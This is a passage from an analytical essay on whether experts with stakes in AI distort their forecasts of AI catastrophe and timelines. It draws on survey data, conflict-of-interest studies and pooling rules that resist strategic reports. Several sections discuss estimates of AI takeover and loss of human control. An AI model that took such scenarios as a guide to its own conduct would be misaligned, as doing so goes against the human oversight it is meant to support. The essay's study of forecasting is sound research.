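The pattern did not appear for solar power. *The effects of expert selection, elicitation design, and R&D assumptions on experts' estimates of the future costs of photovoltaics* (Verdolini, Anadón and colleagues, 2015) pooled five surveys of 65 experts and found that the type of employer made no difference to the central estimates. Experts gave lower future costs in face-to-face interviews than online. *Quantifying the Effects of Expert Selection and Elicitation Design on Experts' Confidence* (Nemet, Anadón and Verdolini, 2017) combined 16 surveys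 on five technologies and found that private-sector experts generally gave narrower ranges than academics and officials.

Errors shared by the whole field may have mattered more than differences between employers. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) checked earlier forecasts against 2019 costs and found that experts had underestimated progress in almost all the technologies.

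Some members of drug advisory committees have a more direct stake. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks these outside experts to vote on whether to approve a drug, and some have taken money from its maker or from competitors. Lurie, Almeida and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns*, found only a weak link between these ties and votes. Excluding members with such ties would have made the votes less favorable to the drug at most meetings but would not have changed the majority at any of them.

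*Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) covers nearly 1,400 members who voted between 1997 and 2011. Compared with members without such ties, members with financial ties only to the drug's maker had about 1.5 times the odds of voting for the drug, and those who sat on an advisory board for that company alone had about five times the odds. If a member without such ties had an even chance of voting for the drug, these ratios would imply probabilities of about 60% and 83%. Members with ties to both the maker and its competitors showed no clear bias.

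These votes influence a decision, as a forecaster with a target hopes to do. The size of the effect depends on the kind of tie the adviser has to the company. But companies choose their advisers, and a firm is likely to invite doctors who already think well of its products and would vote for the drug even if they had never been paid.

### Understating danger, and overstating it

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) argue in *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* that climate scientists tend to understate the effects of warming, although critics have long accused them of exaggerating to win funding and influence. They found that several important effects had exceeded the projections of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and that overestimates were less common. They also describe scientists' caution about ozone loss over the Arctic and the possible collapse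 of the West Antarctic ice sheet.

Their explanation is that scientists prize restraint and fear that a dramatic claim will make them look unprofessional. This resembles the reputational incentive to stay near the accepted view, except that it pushes only toward understatement, because overstating a danger hurts a scientist's reputation more than understating it. The understatement may also be sincere, because scientists can learn to demand stronger evidence for alarming conclusions and still report what they believe.

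The evidence is a collection of cases, and someone arguing the opposite could collect others. Temperature forecasts, which are the easiest to check, don't show much bias. *Evaluating the performance of past climate model projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections with later temperatures. Ten matched, and 14 did after adjustment for differences between the assumed and actual levels of greenhouse gases and other influences. The panel's reports also need agreement from many people, so their cautious wording may come more from negotiation than from any one scientist's caution.

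Weather forecasters face the opposite pressure, to overstate risk. In *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), the statistician Nate Silver describes how the Weather Channel, an American broadcaster, exaggerated small chances of rain. When it forecast a 20% chance, it rained about 5% of the time. Viewers resent unexpected rain far more than a dry day after a warning, and a former vice president of the company told Silver that an unbiased forecast would probably get it into trouble. Television viewers and scientific colleagues punish different mistakes, so the same kind of forecaster could overstate or understate risk depending on the audience.

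### From growth forecasts to AI risk

Most of these forecasters gain from publicity for their own forecasts. A consultant who predicts a boom wants newspapers to print the consultant's name, whereas a shareholder on an AI risk panel may want to change the panel's average. Keeping individual answers confidential would remove much of the reward for seeking attention and much of the fear of embarrassment, but the shareholder would have the same incentive to lie, and the lie would be harder to trace. The drug votes and stock recommendations are closer parallels to the AI risk panel, since a committee's vote can help to get a drug approved and an analyst's "buy" can move the share price.

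Growth figures come out within months, so a consultant who exaggerates too much soon proves inaccurate. Nobody will be able to check a forecast of catastrophe by 2050 in time for the answer to matter. In the publicity model, a bold forecaster still has to be right occasionally. Laster and colleagues also mention a simpler possibility, the "Rolodex hypothesis", in which journalists call a permanent optimist or pessimist because they want an extreme view, whether or not it ever proves correct. That seems to describe public debate about AI better, since a forecaster can be famous for a number for 25 years before anyone learns whether it was reasonable.

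Without an outcome to compare forecasts with, evaluators can judge an AI risk forecaster only by what other experts think, which gives the forecaster more reason to stay close to the accepted view. But quick checks don't guarantee honesty either. The Weather Channel could compare its forecasts with the weather every day, yet it kept overstating the chance of rain because its viewers preferred that.

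The two-audience method is the easiest to apply to AI risk forecasts because it doesn't require a known outcome. A researcher could compare what people report on a confidential panel with what the same people tell investors, legislators or the press. A gap would suggest that some of them are adjusting their numbers, but it wouldn't show which version they believe. The two statements are also rarely about the same event and date.

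If a stake multiplied a forecaster's odds by 1.5, as ties to a drug's maker did for committee votes, a belief of 5% would become a report of about 7%. A factor of five would make it 21%. The comparison is rough, because votes on a drug differ greatly from probabilities of catastrophe, and few committee members had $44 million at stake. But the odds implied by forecasts of 1% and 30% differ by a factor of more than 40, so a distortion of the size found in drug committees would account for only part of the disagreement between experts who give those forecasts.

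## Do forecasters exaggerate AI risk or AI timelines?

If people with a stake in AI distort their forecasts, their answers should differ from those of people with little at stake. LEAP allows a rough comparison because it collects answers to the same questions from AI experts, superforecasters and the general public.

### What the expert panels report

In its spring 2026 survey on catastrophes, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panelists to consider two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or beats the best humans at both mental and physical work. The median expert gave these chances that AI directly kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years:

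| Progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

A reader who wants a single risk figure has to estimate how likely rapid progress is. An alarmist could therefore exaggerate either the risk within a scenario or the probability of the scenario. Experts also disagreed about whether a disaster would kill a tenth of humanity, and some expected smaller accidents to lead to protective laws first.

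Superforecasters were more worried than experts about smaller disasters. They put the chance that AI causes an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 at 70%, compared with 62% for experts and 35% for the public.

Superforecasters also expected faster progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey on timelines, the median superforecaster expected artificial general intelligence by 2047 and the median expert by 2050, if it arrives this century. Asked when AI would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, superforecasters said 2028, experts 2030 and the public 2037. Superforecasters build their reputation on accuracy, and most don't work in AI, so these answers are no evidence that experts shorten their timelines to impress anybody.

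The summaries of these two surveys do not split the experts by employer. When the institute introduced the panel in 2025, it reported no systematic differences between computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals. Honest reporting would produce this result, but so would stakes that push in opposite directions within each group. With only 57 industry panelists, a modest difference could also go unnoticed.

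Earlier panels found a wider gap between experts and superforecasters. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) describes the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together 169 people from June to October 2022. The median AI specialist put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, the figures were 12% and about 2%. Months of discussion, with prizes for persuasive arguments, barely narrowed the gap.

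Specialists in nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens also put the extinction risk from their own subject several times higher than superforecasters did. They had no AI companies to promote, so the similar gap for AI is not clear evidence of hype. People may study a danger because it worries them, or years of studying it may make it seem larger. Specialists in any field could also give higher estimates because they want their work to seem important.

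Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) later tried to find out why the two camps disagreed. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, they chose 22 people for their opposing views. The concerned group, all specialists, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The skeptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%, so the two groups' odds differed by a factor of about 200. The largest difference seen in the drug committees was fivefold. Even if both camps had distorted their odds by that much in opposite directions, their undistorted odds would still differ by a factor of about eight.

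### Surveys of researchers, and what the wording does

Surveys reach many more people than panels do, but a smaller share of those invited take part. In 2023 AI Impacts emailed people who had published at leading AI venues and received 2,778 responses from 18,459 working addresses, or 15%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which borrowed one of the survey's questions, reports that the 1,321 people who received that question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the chance that future AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". A minority with very high estimates raised the mean above the median.

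Other respondents received a version that named a cause, people's inability to control advanced AI systems. Naming the cause doubled the median from 5% to 10% without changing anybody's stake, even though extinction through loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any cause. A third version asked only about the next hundred years, and its median was again 5%.

Timelines also depend on how the question is worded. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organization RAND, estimates that framing can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median date at which machines outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, so a change of wording can matter about as much as that year of news did.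 The 2023 respondents gave 2116 for the full automation of labor, 69 years later. An outsider who saw only one of these answers could accuse the field of hype or complacency, depending on which one.

Forecasts can also differ because people mean different things by terms such as "catastrophic". *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, September 2026) reproduced results from a survey by MIT and the University of Queensland, in which experts estimated the chance of catastrophic harm from AI between 2025 and 2030. They gave 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities and 12.8% for false information. LEAP's median expert gave a 1% chance of catastrophe by 2030, even with rapid progress, but LEAP counts an event as a catastrophe only if a tenth of humanity dies. Few experts in the other survey can have meant that when they gave false information a 12.8% chance of causing catastrophic harm.

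*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment and 72% wanted more priority for safety research. In the 2023 survey, 38% to 51% gave at least a 10% chance, depending on the wording, so the rise may be small. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November 2026 that more than half of the researchers in a newer survey favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. That preference implies that many researchers would now have a reason to want a high group figure published, if they were willing to misreport.

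### Industry, academia and safety research

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, compared people by type of work. He emailed 1,090 people and 111 responded, about 10%. They rated their agreement with statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
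| Artificial general intelligence is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

People who build AI commercially differ from academics by less than half a point on every statement. They are slightly more likely to call the risks overstated, but less likely to call safety work a waste of time. If companies were the source of exaggerated fear, their engineers would probably sound more alarmed than university researchers.

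Safety researchers' answers differ greatly from those of both groups, but very few of them answered, probably seven, since every average in their column is a multiple of one seventh. Most came from a single AI safety fellowship program in Cambridge. They had chosen to work on AI safety and been selected by the program, so we can't tell how much of the difference in their answers comes from selection. The survey also asked for agreement with statements instead of probabilities, so it can't be used to estimate how much anyone inflates a number.

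### Numbers in public

People also give figures under their own names, in interviews and online. Scribner and Alexander collected several of them, and two more come from 2026:

| Person | Position | Figure | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy | AI safety researcher | 99.99% | "Doom" |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Left OpenAI in 2024, started a nonprofit on AI risk | About 80% | AI kills everyone |
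| Elon Musk | Head of an AI company | About 20% | "Doom" |
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive of Anthropic | 10–25% | A catastrophic outcome |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Left Google in 2023 | 10–20% | "Doom" |
| Evan Hubinger | Anthropic | Over 10% | Human extinction within a decade |
| Paul Christiano | Board of the OpenAI Foundation | Nearer 10% than 1% | AI takeover within a year |
| Yann LeCun | Founder of an AI company | Much less likely than nuclear holocaust | "Doom" |

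In this table, people who run AI companies are at both ends of the argument, and so are people who don't. The numbers are also for different events. Some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control, so two people with the same beliefs would give different figures if they defined the word differently.

Journalists also choose whom to quote, and a person with a striking number makes a better story than one who says 2%. LEAP's median expert never appears in such lists. Hinton himself told CNN in August 2026 that anybody who gives such a probability is making a wild guess. The economist Harford (2026) points out in *The problem with P(doom)* that people make predictions for attention, reputation and influence as well as accuracy. His example is Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster who advertised his successes heavily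 although his methods worked badly.

Hubinger's number became widely known in September 2026, when he backed Jacob Coxon's resignation post. He called the risk from current models "low", according to The New Indian Express' *'AI could kill us by decade-end'* (2026). Axios also quoted Samuel Marks, who leads research at Anthropic on supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Marks wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that senior employees tend to be more concerned than junior ones.

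Responses to the extinction warning were divided. Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's AI testing center, wrote that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). A senior Pentagon official rejected the warning as a "doom loop" (Constantin 2026, *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*). Security experts told Hall (2026, *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*) that recorded AI incidents called for tighter oversight, not panic.

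### The accusation of hype

Critics who say that AI insiders exaggerate disagree about the motive. Some think insiders do it because fear helps sell their products. Richard Seymour's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), in Jacobin, argues that insiders who warn of extinction are in effect claiming that their own work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. Serazio (2026) makes the same case in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, and Ball (2026), in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, calls extinction a story that the AI industry has imposed on the public.

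Others see warnings about AI risk as an attempt to shape the law. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to get regulations that would favor it over smaller rivals. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made a similar accusation against safety groups in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, where he argued that people who receive salaries or grants for spreading fear of AI have an interest in the panic. Andreessen invests in AI companies, so he has an interest in easing those fears.

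Alexander replies that researchers without a company to promote are just as worried, and that company leaders were worried before they had companies. He points to a 62-page record of a 2013 debate in which Amodei discussed the dangers of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. At the time Amodei had no job in the technology industry, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed.

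That makes it very unlikely that Amodei invented the worry to sell shares. It doesn't show that he reports his number honestly now, because he could have the same history if he believed 5% and reported 15%. The claim about independent researchers is weaker than it sounds, since most respondents to the 2024 survey are academics and Alexander gives no separate figure for company staff. Field's comparison suggests that the two groups have similar views, but it includes about 14 people from industry.

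The sales-pitch theory also doesn't easily explain what some of the alarmed people ask for. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan, both signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development. A slowdown would delay the products that the fear supposedly sells. It could still benefit companies that are already ahead, so the letter is stronger evidence against the sales-pitch theory than against the regulatory capture theory.

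Seymour's article notes that the warnings haven't hurt business. A shareholder who believes this can give a high number without expecting to lose money, while one who believes warnings do hurt business has a reason to give a low one. Investors' reactions to warnings would show which way a shareholder's stake is likely to bias a forecast, but Anthropic had no public share price in September to show how investors reacted to Coxon's post.

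### The accusation of playing it down

Coxon made the opposite accusation, that senior people at AI companies sound calmer in the press than in private. In 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made a similar complaint in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that AI companies have strong financial reasons to avoid effective oversight, and that confidentiality agreements stop staff from voicing concerns. Kokotajlo signed the letter. When he left OpenAI, he had refused to sign a promise not to criticize the company, although this could have cost him $2 million in equity, according to Alexander.

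Such agreements can bias public statements without anybody lying. If a contract penalizes staff for sounding alarmed but not for sounding relaxed, the public hears more from the relaxed staff. A confidential panel would have less of this bias than the press, because an employer can't punish staff for answers it never sees.

Some of the evidence goes against the accusation that AI companies hide their staff's fears. Amodei has publicly put the risk at up to 25%, and Hubinger and Marks spoke up while still employed at Anthropic, two months before its shares went on sale. But people who speak up aren't a random sample of staff, and news reports wouldn't reveal colleagues who privately put the risk at 10% but publicly call it "manageable".

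Marks's remark about senior staff has several possible explanations. Senior employees usually hold more stock and see more unreleased work. Their stock gives them the most to lose from regulation, so their worry may be sincere and based on what they have seen. But if the sales-pitch theory is right, they also have the most to gain from making AI sound dangerously powerful. Marks may also know the worried ones better because he works on safety.

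### People who leave, and people who speak against their employer

Resignations are the best available evidence that individuals mean what they say. Constantin reported that Coxon told Axios he left Anthropic after about four months, two months before his equity would have vested, so he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's value. Kokotajlo risked $2 million. Someone who knew a warning was false would probably not risk that much to give it.

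A personal sacrifice shows that someone is sincere, but not that they are right. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus made this distinction two days after Coxon's post. He rejected the idea that AI would kill everyone by 2030, but thought that Coxon, after about three years at the two companies, could describe what people there were thinking (Marcus 2026, *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*). He also defended Coxon against claims that Coxon was a Democratic Party operative, which he said were made without real evidence.

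People who leave a job often acquire a new stake. Kokotajlo went on to start a nonprofit that warns about AI risk, and such organizations do better when people take the risk seriously. He could still believe his 80% forecast, but his current position doesn't show whether he does. People also leave because their views have changed, so alarm among those who leave is weak evidence of what the colleagues who stay believe.

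Christiano's case is more informative because he has spoken from both outside and inside OpenAI. He left in 2021 and later said, according to Alexander, that there was a "50/50 chance of doom" soon after AI reached human level. By November 2026 he was on the OpenAI Foundation's board and its safety committee. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, speaking as a private citizen, he put the risk of an AI takeover over the next year nearer 10% than 1%, and said it would be significantly higher than 10% if developers raced ahead without precautions (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He also saw about a one-third chance of superintelligence within a year if the industry did not slow down.

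Multiplying that third by his earlier 50% gives about 17%, which is compatible with his new answer for a race without precautions. The comparison is rough, because human-level AI is not superintelligence and "doom" is broader than takeover, but joining the board doesn't seem to have softened his view. He also told AI companies, including OpenAI, to stop improving their training algorithms for now because their security is too weak to prevent theft. That advice went against OpenAI's commercial interest.

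### What the accuracy of past forecasts adds

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute checked the 2022 tournament's short-term questions in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* and found that superforecasters and AI specialists had both underestimated AI progress. For example, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome an average chance of 2.3%, and AI specialists 8.6%. If the specialists had exaggerated AI progress to seem important, their short-term forecasts should have been too high.

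The specialists, who had more at stake, were closer to the truth. An observer who began with no opinion about which group to trust on AI progress should have favoured the specialists by almost four to one after that question alone. Across all subjects, though, the two groups were about equally accurate, and people's accuracy on short-term questions was not correlated with their estimates of existential risk. The check therefore shows that the specialists did not exaggerate progress. It does not show whether they exaggerated danger, because someone can underestimate progress on benchmarks and still overestimate the risk of extinction.

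Answers to LEAP's repeated questions suggest something similar for 2025 and 2026. Panelists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, which Nate Silver devised to rank inventions. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8 and farming at 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered in summer 2025 and again nine months later, in spring 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, about where the experts had started.

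This is what we would expect if the experts had known something in 2025 that others learned later. It could also happen if superforecasters copied the experts' published answers, or if everyone got caught up in the same excitement. It doesn't look like the experts were correcting an exaggeration, since they would then have lowered their forecasts toward the others'.

Experts may still be underestimating how fast AI is improving. In spring 2026 the median expert expected the best AI to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, the research group METR, which measures this, put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours.

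### Who joins the field, and who answers

Selection can make a group's estimate high even when everyone answers honestly. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* shows how large this effect can be. People who came to an event at Harvard about AI and existential risk answered an adapted version of the 2023 question beforehand. Their median answer fell in the range from 40% to 60%, compared with 5% among researchers. The paper also lists other reasons for the gap: its question assumed that nobody would impede AI development, people answered in ranges instead of free numbers, and AI had improved for more than two years between the surveys. None of these seems large enough to explain a tenfold difference, so the main cause is most likely that people who were already worried about AI were more inclined to attend.

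Surveys of researchers face a weaker form of the same problem. Suppose 40% of respondents give at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, and researchers who hold that view are twice as likely to respond as the rest. The true share among everybody invited would then be 25%, or 18% if they are three times as likely. With a 15% response rate, nobody could rule out either case from the responses alone.

AI Impacts described the survey in its invitation as being about progress in AI, not danger, and offered participants a gift card, a prepaid card or a charitable donation. Both precautions give unworried people a reason to answer. A threefold difference in response rates would be surprising under those conditions, but worried researchers could easily be somewhat more willing to spend time on the subject.

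People who think AI is safe rarely become safety researchers, and people who think it is sure to kill everybody rarely take jobs making it more capable. So a difference in views between the groups need not mean that a job changed anybody's mind or that anybody lied. Field also found that the least concerned respondents knew the least about ideas from safety research. Reading about those ideas may make people more concerned, but people who are already concerned also read more about them, and a survey that asks each person once can't show which came first.

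### Different evidence, or the same evidence read differently

Insiders may know more than outsiders. Axios, whose reporters had spoken to dozens of people at AI companies over several months, argued that ignoring insiders would be reckless because they see models before the public does. If private evidence explained most of the disagreement, outsiders should come to agree with insiders as the models are released, and discussion should bring their views closer.

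Neither side changed its forecasts much during the 2023 discussions, which had 22 participants. The organizers then looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds. The answer to one of the best questions they found would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point out of 20. The two sides were much closer on a broader question about the next thousand years. The skeptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. Much of their dispute was therefore about how soon and how suddenly things could go wrong.

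Sarma and colleagues likewise observe that people with similar training, who work at the same organization and look at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk. Colleagues usually have a common interest in their employer's share price, so that interest can't explain why they differ. Personal stakes, such as a reputation for being right or sensible, could still explain some of the disagreement.

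### How researchers could catch a strategic report

None of this evidence would expose a moderately dishonest panel, and the accuracy checks cover only questions that have already resolved. Several research designs could do better, but no known study has used any of them to look for strategic reports on AI risk or timelines.

The most direct test is a randomized experiment in which the organizers would tell half of a panel that their answers will go into a published figure and the other half that only the researchers will see them. A forecaster who wants to move the published figure has a reason to misreport in the first group but not in the second. If opinions are as spread out as on the invented panel of A to E, a panel of LEAP's size (339 people) would have about an 80% chance of detecting a distortion that multiplied everybody's odds by 1.6.

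But if shareholders understate the risk and campaigners overstate it, the distortions could cancel out and leave the two halves with the same average. To avoid this, the organizers would have to ask forecasters about their stakes beforehand and compare people with similar stakes. With only LEAP's 57 industry panelists, the experiment could reliably detect the distortion only if it multiplied odds by at least about three.

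Randomizing whether people sign their answers would reveal a concern for reputation, but not a wish to move the group figure, because signing an answer doesn't change its effect on that figure.

Comparing the same person's forecasts before and after their stake changes would also be informative, but the change in stake should not depend on the person's opinion. Resignations are a poor test, since people often resign because of their opinions. Share sales with a timetable fixed in advance, such as those of Anthropic's staff, are better. A researcher could ask employees for forecasts just before and after such a sale and compare any change with the change in forecasts from outsiders who read the same news. Because staff would still own more than half of their shares, their forecasts might change little even if their stake influenced them.

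Researchers could test for exaggeration without an experiment by comparing forecasters' confidential answers with their public ones, a method that worked on stock analysts. So far, the closest thing to such a comparison is what Coxon has said about his colleagues.

Organizers can also ask forecasters to predict one another's answers. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) asked experts when computers might have conscious experiences and how they expected their peers to answer. Forecasters who inflate their own answers to raise the average have no reason to inflate their predictions of other people's answers, particularly if accurate predictions earn a prize. Widespread exaggeration would therefore tend to push the answers above the predictions. But honest people can misjudge their colleagues. If Coxon is right that insiders hide their fears, each of them would underestimate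 how worried the others are, and honest answers on a confidential survey would also be higher than the predictions.

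## What can be done when honesty cannot be guaranteed?

An organizer who suspects dishonest reports still has to publish a group forecast, usually long before anyone could prove the dishonesty. The organizer can pool the reports in a way that limits how far dishonest ones move the group forecast, but this usually makes it somewhat less accurate when everyone is honest.

### Groups that push the same way

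Suppose that all 100 members of a panel believe the risk is 2%. One member who reports 100% raises the average by about one point, half the honest figure, and leaves the median at 2%. The table shows what larger groups can do, with a trimmed mean that drops the ten highest and ten lowest reports:

| Members who report 100% | Average | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 2% | 2% |
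| 10 | 11.8% | 2% | 2% |
| 20 | 21.6% | 14.3% | 2% |
| 30 | 31.4% | 26.5% | 2% |
| 49 | 50.0% | 49.8% | 2% |
| 51 | 52.0% | 52.2% | 100% |

Statisticians use the term breakdown point for the share of dishonest reports needed to move a pooled figure arbitrarily far. The median's breakdown point is half the panel. A trimmed mean's is just over the share of reports dropped at each end, which is a tenth here. On a scale with no upper limit, a single report can move the average any distance. If one of 100 forecasters says that AI will arrive in the year 1,000,000, the average date moves by about 10,000 years. Probabilities cannot exceed 100%, which limits how far one report can move their average. The logarithmic pool breaks down with a single report of 0% or 100%.

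The median still gives the honest answer with 49 colluders, but with 51 it gives 100%, a worse result than the other two rules give.

On a real panel, honest members disagree, so a bloc moves the median well before it makes up half the panel. LEAP has 57 industry panelists among its 339 experts. If all 57 reported 100%, the median would be the 170th lowest of the other 282 reports, which is their 60th percentile. If all 57 reported zero, it would be their 40th percentile. The industry bloc could therefore move the median a lot on a question where the other experts are far apart, and very little where they are close together. If LEAP averaged the answers instead, 57 reports of 100% would make the result at least about 17%, whatever everyone else reported.

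People with the same stake may skew their forecasts in the same direction without ever discussing it. If they do collude, paying them for accuracy may not stop them, since colluders can profit from most scoring rules.

### How much to trim

An organizer can set the share of reports trimmed from each end to match the size of the largest group likely to push in one direction. For a panel like LEAP, a trimmed mean would have to drop 17% of reports at each end, about a third in total, to withstand all the industry panelists.

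Pooling with a trimmed mean or median instead of an average loses a modest amount of accuracy if honest forecasters' errors are independent and follow a bell curve. Under those conditions, an average of 100 forecasts is as precise as a trimmed mean of 106 that drops a tenth at each end, one of 120 that drops a quarter at each end, or a median of 157. The real loss is probably smaller, because forecasters who read the same papers make similar errors, which no pooling rule can remove.

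Estimates of a small risk are skewed, however, with many near zero and a few much higher. Trimming equal numbers from both ends therefore lowers the result even when everyone is honest, as it did on the invented panel of A to E. Organizers should announce the trimming share before they see the reports, because otherwise they could choose the share that gives the result they want.

Trimming does the most harm when the high reports come from the people who know most. Suppose that 90 members of a panel believe 2%, and ten who have tested an unreleased model believe 40%. The average is 5.8%. A trimmed mean that drops the ten highest and ten lowest reports gives 2%, as does the median, so the new evidence has no effect. But ten campaigners who believed 2% and reported 40% would produce the same reports. An organizer who gives the ten a one-in-ten chance of being right, and otherwise trusts the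 90, should publish 5.8%, because publishing 2% in effect treats that chance as zero.

When everyone is honest, the average is hard to beat. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2022) compares pooling rules with an ideal forecaster who has seen all the experts' evidence. It assumes, roughly, that each further expert's evidence adds less than the last. With five experts, averaging always achieves at least 34% of the ideal forecaster's improvement on the starting estimate, and no rule that uses only the forecasts can guarantee more than 36%. An organizer who also knows the starting estimate can guarantee 41% by moving the average further away from it.

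On a large panel, this correction moves the average about 1.7 times as far from the starting estimate, and it multiplies the effect of a lie by the same factor. One report of 100% on the panel of 100 would then raise the figure by about 1.7 points instead of one. The correction is meant to recover information from honest experts, but it would make a dishonest panel's forecast worse.

### Several risks at once

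The geometric median is the forecast with the smallest total distance to all the reports, and it keeps a panel's figures for linked risks consistent. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a tug-of-war. Each forecaster pulls the published forecast towards their own report, always with the same force, and it settles where the pulls cancel out.

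A report's pull on the geometric median does not grow with distance, so an extreme report pulls no harder than a moderate one in the same direction. If 51 of 100 forecasters give the same forecast, the geometric median stays there whatever the other 49 report. More generally, no minority can move it arbitrarily far.

The geometric median is always a weighted average of the reports, so its probabilities sum to one. If three forecasters are each certain of a different outcome, it gives each outcome a probability of one third, whereas taking the median separately for each outcome would give all three zero.

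A forecaster can still gain by misreporting to change the direction of their pull on the result. With three forecasters, the pulls cancel only when they are 120 degrees apart. In El-Mhamdi and colleagues' simplest example, reporting honestly leaves the result up to 15% further from one forecaster's target than their best lie would.

Lying can gain a forecaster much more on larger panels. El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that there is no limit to the factor by which a lie can bring the result closer to the target, so the geometric median is not even approximately strategyproof in general. Their proof uses a panel whose reports fall almost along a line, such as one that disagrees strongly about loss of control and hardly at all about misuse. The results that one more forecaster could produce then form a very flat oval. An honest report gives a point on the oval's edge, which may be much further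 from the target than the nearest point on the edge.

The forecaster's most effective lie is to move their report closer to the line along which the others disagree. If everyone does this, the reports cluster even more tightly around that line, and the reward for lying grows. El-Mhamdi and colleagues call this a vicious cycle that could leave the panel ignoring every question except the most divisive one.

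A forecaster can gain a lot by misreporting only if their target is in a very particular place, so large gains should be rare. El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that the gain has an upper limit when there are enough forecasters and their reports are independent draws from a smooth distribution. The limit depends on how much more sharply the total distance curves in some directions than in others. If the sharpest curvature is four times the gentlest, the limit is between 25% and 300%. The theorem covers only forecasts with at least five dimensions, and it assumes independent reports, which a panel of colleagues who share evidence doesn't produce.

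These results also assume that forecasters care about every risk equally. On the earlier panel of X, Y and Z, the geometric median puts the total risk at 7.3%. If X copies Y's forecast, two of the three reports match, so the rule publishes Y's forecast and the total rises to the 10% that X believes. The published forecast is then further from X's true forecast overall, but X may care only about the total. El-Mhamdi and colleagues suggest stretching the scale for some questions before taking the geometric median, to weaken pulls on the most divisive questions. To do this well, the organizer would have to know what the forecasters care about.

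### Giving more weight to a good record

An organizer can give more influence to people who do well on test questions, instead of limiting everyone's influence. The statistician Roger Cooke's method does this by testing experts on questions whose answers the organizer knows or soon will. Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, recommends about ten such questions by default. For each question, the expert gives the five values that they think the answer has a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of falling below.

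These points divide the possible answers into six intervals with probabilities $p = (0.05, 0.20, 0.25, 0.25, 0.20, 0.05)$. If $s_i$ is the share of true answers that fell in interval $i$ and $N$ is the number of questions, the method calculates

$$2N\sum_{i=1}^{6} s_i \ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}$$

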